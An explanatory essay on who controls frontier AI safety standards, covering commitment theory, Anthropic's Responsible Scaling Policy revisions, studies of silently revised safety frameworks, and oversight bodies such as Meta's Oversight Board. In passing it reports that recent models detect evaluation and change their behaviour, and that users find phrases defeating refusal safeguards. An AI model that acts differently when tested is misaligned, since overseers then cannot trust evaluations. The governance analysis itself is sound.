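# Independent multi-stakeholder bodies and the power to change AI safety standards

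## What it means to hold a safety standard

An AI safety standard is a written rule that states what an AI developer must test, what results count as dangerous, and what must happen after a dangerous result. The standards discussed here apply to frontier AI models, which *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. One of the paper's examples is a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon.

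Developers write most of these standards themselves. A standard that a developer writes and publishes for itself is usually called a safety framework, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one example. The developer is then also the standard's holder, the party with the final say over its text, and can make a unilateral change, rewriting the rule that binds it without anyone else's consent. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and described these voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually operates for the most capable systems, though he granted that they are the weakest institutional design in his sample.

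The alternative is a multi-stakeholder holder that is independent of the developers, with votes shared among groups with different interests. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues called for multi-stakeholder processes to produce the standards and for rapid updates to keep pace with the technology. These goals conflict, because every group whose consent a change requires can also delay it.

### Six powers over one clause

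Anderljung and colleagues proposed a minimum content for a frontier standard. The developer assesses the model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it, and outside experts scrutinise the result. A fixed protocol then ties the assessed risk to a decision, which can be unrestricted release, release with safeguards, or no release. If important new information turns up after release, the developer repeats the assessment. Most of this fits into one invented clause:

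> If test T shows capability C, do not release without safeguard S.

Suppose C is the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, T is a set of laboratory problems with a pass mark, and S is extra training that makes the model refuse such requests. There are at least six separate powers that would each let whoever holds them weaken this clause.

The power to write the clause includes the power to choose T. If the writer sets T at flawless unaided success, a dangerous model may never trigger the rule, because partial help from the model could be enough for a determined amateur. The power to amend is the most obvious threat, since it can turn "do not release without S" into "consider S before release". Such a change is also the easiest to catch, because a marked-up comparison of the two versions (a redline) shows it.

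Interpretation leaves no such trace. Suppose a developer gives ten thousand paying customers early access to a model that has passed T. Somebody must decide whether that is a "release". If they decide it isn't, the clause loses much of its force, though its wording hasn't changed. Whoever grants a waiver accepts that the clause applies but excuses one model from it, perhaps for ninety days, perhaps renewably, and enough waivers have the same effect as repealing the clause.

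A standard also depends on checking, because the clause takes effect only if T *shows* C, and the result depends on who runs the test and how hard they try. A tester who gives the model few attempts and poor tools will often find nothing. Even an honest tester may miss the capability because, as Rost notes, recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Finally, a standard depends on the power to punish breaches. If the penalty is smaller than the loss from the delay that a breach avoids, a developer can choose to breach the clause and accept the penalty.

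These powers can belong to different bodies. FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, has several of them, while a committee that controls only the text has one or two. Such a committee could block every amendment for ten years, and a clause could still lose its effect through interpretation and poor testing. Who holds a standard therefore depends on who has the other powers as well as who has the final say over its text.

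### The commitment problem

A developer may adopt the clause sincerely and later want to drop it. The classic example of guarding against such a change is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster classified the reasons and methods for this kind of self-binding. People guard against passion, changes in their preferences, and time inconsistency, which is a tendency to abandon a plan merely because the time to carry it out has arrived. They do so by removing an option, making it less attractive, delaying it, or keeping themselves ignorant of it.

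Time inconsistency is the least intuitive of these, because it can occur without weakness or bad faith. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, so it announces that it will build no dams. But people know that once there are houses on the plain, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the government ends up with the houses it wanted to prevent, even though it chose sensibly at each step.

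Their main example was inflation, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to their Nobel prize, sets it out compactly. Unemployment u falls below its normal level u\* only when inflation π turns out higher than people expected (πᵉ) when they agreed their wages:

u = u\* − α(π − πᵉ)

The policymaker would like zero inflation and an unemployment rate somewhat below normal, at ku\* with k less than 1. It therefore tries to minimise

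(u − ku\*)² + γπ²

where γ is the weight it gives to inflation. Before people agree their wages, the best promise is zero inflation. Afterwards πᵉ can no longer move, and a little inflation buys lower unemployment at almost no cost, so the policymaker's best choice satisfies γπ = α(u − ku\*). The public can do this calculation too. It expects exactly the inflation it is going to get, unemployment stays at u\*, and inflation settles at

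π = α(1 − k)u\* / γ

If normal unemployment is 6 percent, k is one half, and α and γ both equal 1, the result is 3 percent inflation with 6 percent unemployment. A policymaker who could not go back on the promise would have had zero inflation with the same unemployment.

The developer's position is similar. It publishes the clause while capability C is still some way off, and others act on the promise: a legislature puts off a bill, and a cautious rival adopts a similar rule. By the time a model passes T, the developer has already received most of these benefits, and keeping the promise means delaying a release. If anything, the developer's case is worse. The government in the model breaks its word even though it wants exactly what its citizens want, whereas a developer also has to consider its investors and competitors.

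Concern for reputation gives a safety standard some protection. The Royal Swedish Academy describes later work in which policymakers keep inflation low without a binding rule, because breaking their promise would raise inflation expectations for years. A developer that expects to make many more promises has a similar reason to keep its promise on safety. That reason weakens if its managers come to believe that the next release will decide the whole competition.

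The classic remedy is to give the decision to someone else. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the formula, the appointment raises γ, and at γ = 3 the 3 percent falls to 1 percent. New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom later made their central banks more independent, and the Royal Swedish Academy reports that empirical research supports the expectation that independence lowers inflation without raising average unemployment.

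Rogoff's central banker is deliberately unrepresentative, so a body that merely mirrored society's mix of views would not solve the problem in his model. Such a body might still help with an AI developer, which may well put less weight on safety than the public does. But delegating an AI standard does less than delegating the release decision would, because the holder of the standard controls only its text and the developer still decides whether to release. A central bank, by contrast, sets monetary policy itself.

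### Rules that nobody can change

The hardest standard to change is not necessarily the best one. In the chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes Spinoza's admiring remark that the kings of Persia had no power to repeal an established law. But in Spinoza's source, the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, King Darius signs a decree at his officials' urging, discovers that it condemns Daniel, whom he wants to save, and cannot withdraw it.

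People who write AI standards know little about the models the standards will cover. Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and they conceded that their own definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for regulatory use. Every term of the invented clause can fail. The questions in T may leak into training data, so that a pass shows only that the model memorized the answers. Users may find a phrase that defeats S within a week of release. C may turn out to be something any library already provides, in which case the clause holds back a useful model and protects nobody. If the clause could not be changed, the public would keep bearing the harm from the first two errors, and the developer would keep bearing the harm from the third.

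Economists who accepted the commitment problem shared this worry. The Royal Swedish Academy points out that fixed rules have to be simple in practice, and that a simple rule that makes no allowance for unforeseen events can do worse than discretion. Rogoff's ideal central banker places a "large, but finite" weight on inflation, because a banker who cared about nothing else would let employment swing too widely after a large supply shock. Kydland and Prescott also allowed for change. They wanted rules simple enough that any departure from them is obvious, and a process, such as a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect, that makes change slow except in an emergency. Two years is a very long time in AI, and somebody would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

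A standards body that could never revise its founders' text would also face an objection of principle from developers, and from a public whose view of the risks had changed. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, raised the same issue about government, asking how rule by consent can be compatible with a founding generation that pre-empts the consent of later ones.

### Learning and pressure

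A good holder of a safety standard allows changes that come from learning and blocks those that come from pressure. A change comes from learning if it responds to a new fact about the danger, the test or the safeguard, and the party that adopted the clause would have written it differently had it known that fact. Changes made under pressure respond to the cost of keeping the clause, such as when a rival has released a product or investors are impatient, though nothing new has come to light about the risk.

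The two kinds of argument are distinct in principle but arise together in practice, because a developer looks hardest at the flaws of T when T is blocking a release. Some arguments belong to both kinds. If a competitor has already released a model with capability C and no safeguard, holding back a second one may prevent little further harm. That is both a new fact about risk and a form of competitive pressure, and the developer's own staff may not know which of the two influenced them.

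In *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine essay with the same title as Elster's book and adapted from a lecture, Pelc (2026) asks students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. If Ulysses had spotted a reef from the mast, he would have shouted to be released, just as he did when he heard the Sirens. The rowers had wax in their ears and would have missed the warning.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models the problem with a person saving for later. When she plans, she values θU(c) + W(k), where c is present spending, k is savings, U and W measure the satisfaction from each, and θ is the strength of a need she will discover only later. When she chooses, she values θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1 because of temptation. Her choice then depends only on the ratio θ/β, so a greater need and a stronger temptation affect it in the same way. If an outsider could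 verify θ, a contract could prescribe the right choice for every case. But if only she can see θ, any freedom to spend more when she needs to also lets her spend more when she is merely tempted.

The best arrangement in their model always includes a floor, a minimum of savings that no claim of need can lower. Under certain conditions on how needs vary, the best arrangement is just a floor with complete freedom above it. By analogy, an AI standard might set a minimum safeguard and let the developer choose anything stricter. The 2006 paper also concluded that with two possible levels of need, the best arrangement never requires wasting resources, which economists call money-burning. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) showed that this was wrong and that the best contract can include waste. Such waste deters weaker claims of need, and a waiting period that costs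 a developer revenue without enriching anyone could do the same.

The condition about verification is the useful one for AI, because whether a claim can be verified depends partly on design. A developer's claim that T is broken remains private information only while outsiders cannot run T. If the holder has the model, the test records and competent staff, it can check many such claims.

### Independence, and whose votes count

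Independence has four lines, and a body can be strong on one and weak on the next.

Appointment rules determine who chooses the members and from which pool. If developers choose them, they can pick lenient members, the reverse of Rogoff's proposal to appoint a central banker who is more averse to inflation than society is. Funding rules determine who pays and whether the payer can stop. A grant that a developer renews every year gives it influence before each vote, and a compulsory levy set by formula mostly removes that influence.

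Information concerns what members can find out without the developer's help. According to Rost, all oversight depends on overseers being able to evaluate for themselves what they oversee. He adopts a three-part account of accountability in which an overseer can observe conduct, demand a justification and impose consequences. Even a body with distinguished members fails the first part, observing conduct, if it reads only the developer's summary of T.

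Removal concerns who can dismiss a member and on what grounds. The law that created the Federal Trade Commission, the American antitrust and consumer-protection agency, let the president dismiss its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump nevertheless dismissed two of them in March 2025 without giving a cause (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and lost. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that the heads of agencies exercising executive power cannot be protected from dismissal without cause. In a companion case, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

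In Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Slaughter argues that independence lets commissioners decide on the merits and the facts, while James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, replies that every agency must belong to one of the three branches of government. The Supreme Court's ruling does not apply to the members of a purely private standards body, but it means that a federal agency supervising such a body could change course soon after an election.

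Being multi-stakeholder is separate from being independent. A central bank's board can be independent without representing particular groups, and a committee that represents every interest can still depend on one of them for its budget. A body is multi-stakeholder if it divides votes among groups such as developers, independent experts, users, public-interest groups and governments. Consulting these groups is not enough, because a group that can only comment cannot block a decision. Many designs also cap the share of votes that any one interest may hold (a balance rule) and require more than a simple majority to change the text (a supermajority).

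Suppose a committee has twelve votes, developers are capped at four, and an amendment needs eight. Developers who want to weaken a clause must win over four other members. If the other eight members want to strengthen it, they must all vote in favor, so developers can block the change by persuading just one of them. Because a supermajority rule protects the existing text, it matters a great deal who writes the first version.

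Developers may also vote for stricter standards. A developer that already has safeguard S may gladly vote to require it of a rival that does not. Constitution-makers may have a similar motive. Elster came to doubt that constitutions are acts of self-binding after the historian Jens Arup Seip told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view.

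## Safety frameworks that developers write and amend themselves

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and kept a fairly full record of the changes, which makes it the best case for studying what happens when the company bound by a standard can also change it.

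### Who can change Anthropic's policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body attached to the company. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the latest version the company lists, contains the same rule. Nobody outside Anthropic's governance has to agree to a change, and the rule sets no notice period and no test that a change must pass.

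The officer and the chief executive, who propose amendments, also hold most of the other powers over the text. The officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the two together decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether a model satisfies the text and can go ahead.

Outsiders have a smaller role. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcome was safe. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk assessment if the assessment covers a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and Anthropic has cut important material from the public version. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has also had to arrange a review whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, though that review may be private.

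### From a pause commitment to a conditional one

Anthropic built the policy on if-then commitments with the same form as the invented clause about test T, and grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) quotes the central sentence of the 2023 text, in which Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant ASL.

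Version 2.0 loosened this in October 2024. If Anthropic could not immediately put in place the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and the chief executive and the officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu classes this as a weakening that Anthropic did not announce. Anthropic's changelog presented the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards as unchanged. Zhu's classification is arguable, because version 2.2 still required Anthropic to pause training a model that matched one already requiring ASL-3 security, until that security was in place. In the opening summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that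 kept the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 dropped both the clause and the sentence. Anthropic divided the old requirements into a list of things it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Security strong enough to stop state-level thieves from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic weakened its promises about future safeguards but, as Williams and Freund point out, lowered none of those already in operation.

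Anthropic lists nine versions on its policy page, and it published redlines for five of the eight revisions.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes | Anthropic's account of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Original pause commitment | None needed |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Allows interim measures; lengthens the evaluation interval from three months to six | Changelog |
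| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | List of changes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Redline |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaces the pause commitment; adds the Roadmap and Risk Reports | Blog post |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research | Redline |
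| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand external reviews and approve the reviewers | Redline |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Redline |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefines the research threshold again; gives fewer staff the unredacted Risk Reports; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Redline |

Some of these changes tighten the policy, and several of the others have a reasonable technical justification. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard must cover.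 It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that mass misuse was more likely to come from users who got around the model's refusals.

Both arguments may well be right. But one change relaxed a deadline that Anthropic had just missed, and the other narrowed a standard that it was implementing. That is when it is hardest to tell whether a developer is acting on what it has learned or giving in to pressure. No outsider with the power to reject the changes reviewed the evidence.

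### How the "significant lead" condition works

Version 3.0 does contain a duty to delay, in an appendix on competitors. It applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

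A related duty applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay until it does.

Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model. If nobody else is close, the first duty applies. If developers A and B are equally close and both have strong safeguards, the companion duty applies. If A has strong safeguards and B has weak ones, neither duty applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not all its competitors are careful. A safety advocate would probably worry most about this last case. Anthropic must still make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but it need not delay a release to do so.

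Uncertainty also makes delay less likely. Anthropic is committed to delaying only if it has clear evidence about its rivals, and it alone judges that evidence. It concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

The term "highly capable" limits the duty further. Version 3.0 defines it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model that helped an amateur make a pathogen but did not meet that definition would trigger neither duty to delay, however large Anthropic's lead. Anthropic would be bound only by its standing promise to maintain ASL-3 protections or better.

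Anthropic has since redefined the term twice. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed constant. One argument for this exclusion is that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may not be that. But the definition determines when Anthropic may have to stop, and Anthropic did not need anyone else's consent to change it.

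In version 3.1 the company also wrote that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so, but this wording does not oblige it to pause.

### Rival-adjustment clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two other leading developers have made their requirements depend on what rivals do. According to Zhu, section 4.3 of version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities ("High" or "Critical" in OpenAI's terms) without comparable safeguards. Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lets the company consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose, when deciding on deployment.

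A clause like this in effect lets a developer grant itself a waiver once a rival's release has made its own safeguard less useful. This becomes a problem when several developers have the same clause. Suppose three of them promise to keep safeguard S unless a rival releases a comparable model without it. While all three comply, none has grounds to drop S. Once a fourth developer that made no such promise releases such a model, all three have grounds to drop it. The least careful developer then effectively sets the level of protection for the others. If an independent body held the power to grant waivers, it could at least require proof that the rival's model is as dangerous as claimed, and could decide how far the others may relax their safeguards and for how long.

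### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) defended the change partly on the grounds that tests had been much less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models appear before such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, which is unlikely when the results are ambiguous.

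In its defence, Anthropic also said that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called its own highest security level "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, made a similar case in a post. According to Williams and Freund, he thinks sufficient regulation does not look likely, and he acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

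They also describe an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to buy very expensive safeguards or stop work. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the new version but ended with a more positive one, because they preferred an honest account of the constraints to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep.

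Critics reply that people had relied on the promise. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment, or a legislator who saw less need for a law because of it, could not recover what they had given up when the company changed its mind. Williams and Freund record complaints that Anthropic let the commitment appear more binding than it was, and they agree that the company failed to correct that impression. They add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They think people would not react as strongly to a Risk Report in which Anthropic admitted an unacceptable risk and justified deployment anyway.

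Anthropic can point to an escape clause in every version before 3.0, but the clause changed a good deal. Williams and Freund quote the 2023 wording, which covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary commercial competition would hardly qualify. The second version was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and it would then press the US government to act. The claim that the commitment was always conditional is therefore fair for readers of the later footnote but rather weak for people who relied on the original.

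Anthropic did not rely on either clause when it dropped the commitment. It used its ordinary power to amend the policy, which has no such conditions. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, so it broke no rule about changing the text, but it withdrew the promise before the stated exceptions had been used.

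Anthropic's own reasoning also supports giving the power to an outside body. A developer has an incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed, and that incentive would matter less if someone else made the declaration. Anthropic wrote that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. It suggested that, until then, standards-setting organisations and auditors might do some of this work by voluntary agreement.

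### What readers can learn about a revision

A developer that controls its own standard could still face public pressure if people noticed each change. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much people could notice from what developers published about their revisions. The study covers the frameworks of twelve developers, seven of which had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and coded 710 commitment instances. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement that binds the developer to a practice, whether its verb is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

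A change to a commitment counts as material if it alters the scope, the trigger, the responsible party, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses, or the consequence of a result. Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is announced if the reader would learn that this commitment had moved in this direction, and partially announced if the account names the commitment or its general class without the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. With M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

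strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its safety framework between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Zhu classed 28 of them as announced, 31 as partially announced and 27 as silent. By that count, 31 percent of the changes were silent, and 67 percent were either silent or only partially announced.

The pooled results cover eight of the twelve pairs, because xAI published no account of its four revisions. Of 392 material changes in those eight pairs, 64 percent were silent on the strict reading (95 percent confidence interval 59 to 69) and 30 percent on the lenient one. For the changes that were silent only on the strict reading, about a third of the total, developers indicated roughly where the text had changed but not how, so anyone checking had to work that out themselves.

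Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It later removed the number and the dates, and said in its announcement only that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI replaced a commitment to continue enabling external research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog. Meta, by contrast, openly disclosed a very large weakening in its changelog, where it stated that the consequence of a "high" risk rating had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

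Zhu also found that 75 percent of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of these counted as strengthenings, the weakening share of all changes would be 48 percent, but that assumption is too generous because a new commitment may be trivial or may come with the loss of a better one. Zhu's rules also class a change in both directions as a weakening. Without those mixed cases, the original 75 percent falls to 70 percent.

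On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence suggests that developers are vaguer about weakenings, but gives little support to the stronger claim that they leave them out altogether. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent and notes that changelog writers may simply be more enthusiastic about new measures.

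Redlines disclosed changes better than any prose account, partly by definition. Because a redline shows every textual change, Zhu assigned a rate of zero to Anthropic's five redlined revisions and traced one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1, as a check. Anthropic called that revision mostly clarificatory, but it contained five material changes, four of which Zhu coded as weakenings. The redline marked all five, whereas a reader with only the changelog and the version history would have missed two on the strict reading and one on the lenient. But the redline did not show which edits mattered, and nothing Anthropic published said whether the two changes missed on the strict reading strengthened or weakened the framework.

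Anthropic did not publish a redline (a copy with the changes marked) for version 3.0 of its safety framework, the largest revision so far. Because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, a redline would probably have marked nearly every line as changed, and readers would also have needed a list matching each old commitment to its replacement.

The study's main weakness is its coding. Claude models did the first pass, three repeat runs and the later independent checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the material independently. Zhu also wrote the codebook and settled the disputed cases. The models agreed closely on which changes were material, but agreement between the two additional models and Zhu on whether a change was announced fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced. When Zhu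 re-examined the disputed entries, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, so the strict figure is more robust. It is also awkward that Anthropic makes the Claude models, since its own revisions supplied 165 of the 392 changes.

The rate also depends on the unit of counting. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate was 49 percent. The paper includes no comparable study of other industries, so it cannot show whether AI developers are unusually opaque.

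### California's duty to publish and justify changes

California has made part of this disclosure compulsory. According to Zhu, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework. If a developer makes a material modification, it must publish the modified framework and a justification within thirty days. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, does not define "material modification". The European Union's code of practice goes somewhat further by calling for a changelog.

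A developer can justify a revision without listing the changes. Zhu found a strict silent rate of 60 percent for the three revisions before the California law took effect and 67 percent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show what the law caused, but they offer no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, which readers could then check against the text.

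The law also allows a developer to keep more than one document. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The compliance framework has its own changelog covering four versions, but when Zhu collected the material, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts from the website that hosted them, so readers could not verify the changes it listed.

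Even if a developer disclosed every change, it would still control the text. Disclosure can embarrass a developer that weakens its framework, and it gives legislators, customers and employees a chance to object. A consent rule would let some of those people stop the change before it took effect. Under the duty as Zhu describes it, a developer could delete the condition blocking its next release and comply by publishing the new text and its reasons within thirty days.

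## Oversight bodies attached to one company

A company can give outsiders some power to object by creating a body to check its decisions. The body's power depends on who appoints its members, who pays for it, what it can block, and who can change its founding document. The best-documented example is the Oversight Board, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up in 2020 to review its decisions about which posts to leave up or take down.

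### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta pays for the Board through a trust. It initially contributed $130 million, which Lawfare described as six years of funding. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to add more. In May 2026 it committed to fund the Board through 2028 but did not disclose the amount (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*).

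Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), Meta chose the first co-chairs and then selected the other members jointly with them. The Board now recruits its own members and votes on each candidate, and the managers of a company that the trust created formally appoint them. The trustees, whom Meta appoints, cannot remove a member over a content decision. Under the current bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), removal requires a breach of the code of conduct, a two-thirds vote of the other members, and the agreement of the managers and trustees. Meta therefore had a lot of influence over the first members but has much less over their successors.

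The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying one out would break the law. The Board also decides what Meta's content policies mean in the case before it. If identical posts in a parallel context remain online, Meta must consider whether it can feasibly apply the ruling to them too. The Board can only advise on changes to the policies themselves. Meta must consider its recommendations and report publicly on what it did about them, but it doesn't have to adopt any.

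Meta can amend the charter only with the agreement of a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the Board, which is a much stronger safeguard than the one on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. But the safeguard may have a gap, because under the bylaws the trust agreement prevails over the charter wherever the two conflict. In a deed published by the Oversight Board (2023), the trustees amended that agreement with the consent of the corporate trustee and of Meta, which set up the trust. The amendment was technical and was meant to keep the trust valid under Delaware law. But if Meta and the trustees can amend the trust agreement without the Board's consent, they could in principle use it to override the charter.

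### What happened when Meta changed the rules

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it the Hateful Conduct policy. Among other changes, the new policy allowed users to allege mental illness or abnormality on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. Meta also announced that day that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. The Board had to apply the new policy in future cases, but the charter gave it no vote on the change.

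The Board gave its main response in April 2025, when it published rulings in eleven cases. It criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and noted that the company had published nothing about any prior human rights assessment. It asked Meta to assess the effects of the changes and to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy. All of this was advice, and the rulings were binding only on the posts under review. The Board overturned Meta's original decisions to leave up three posts from the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom, while a majority of members upheld its decisions to leave up two videos about transgender people.

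A more combative Board could have read the new wording narrowly, case by case, but Meta could then have made it more explicit. Under the charter, the Board judges whether Meta's decisions are consistent with Meta's policies and values, both of which Meta writes. The Board's precedents also depend on the policies' wording, since an earlier ruling is "highly persuasive" only when the facts and the applicable policies are substantially similar.

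An AI developer could do the same with the invented clause about test T. If an outside panel with binding power to apply the clause rules that early access for paying customers counts as a release, the developer must withdraw the model. But the developer can then add "other than early access" to the clause, and the panel has to apply the new text to the next model.

Binding rulings are useful because they stop a company from ignoring its own rules or misreading them in its own favour, and force it to change a rule openly if it wants a different result. But an oversight body can block that change only if it has a vote on amendments. Meta gave its Oversight Board a vote on amendments to the Board's charter, but not on changes to Meta's content policies.

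### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's main oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, works through the company's board of directors. When Anthropic described the Trust in September 2023, it had five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors and, after a phase-in period, a majority. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors.

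The phase-in ran late. Anthropic had expected the Trust to choose three of five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company still listed only four directors in total. Later that month the Trust appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

Electing a majority of directors gives the Trust indirect influence over the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the board approves changes to the policy. The Trust cannot tell directors how to vote on those changes, because they owe their duties to the company and not to whoever elected them.

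Version 3.0 gave the Trust a veto in one situation. According to Williams and Freund, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a model relies partly on a marginal-risk comparison with rivals' models. The veto is well placed because such comparisons can easily lower safeguards across the industry.

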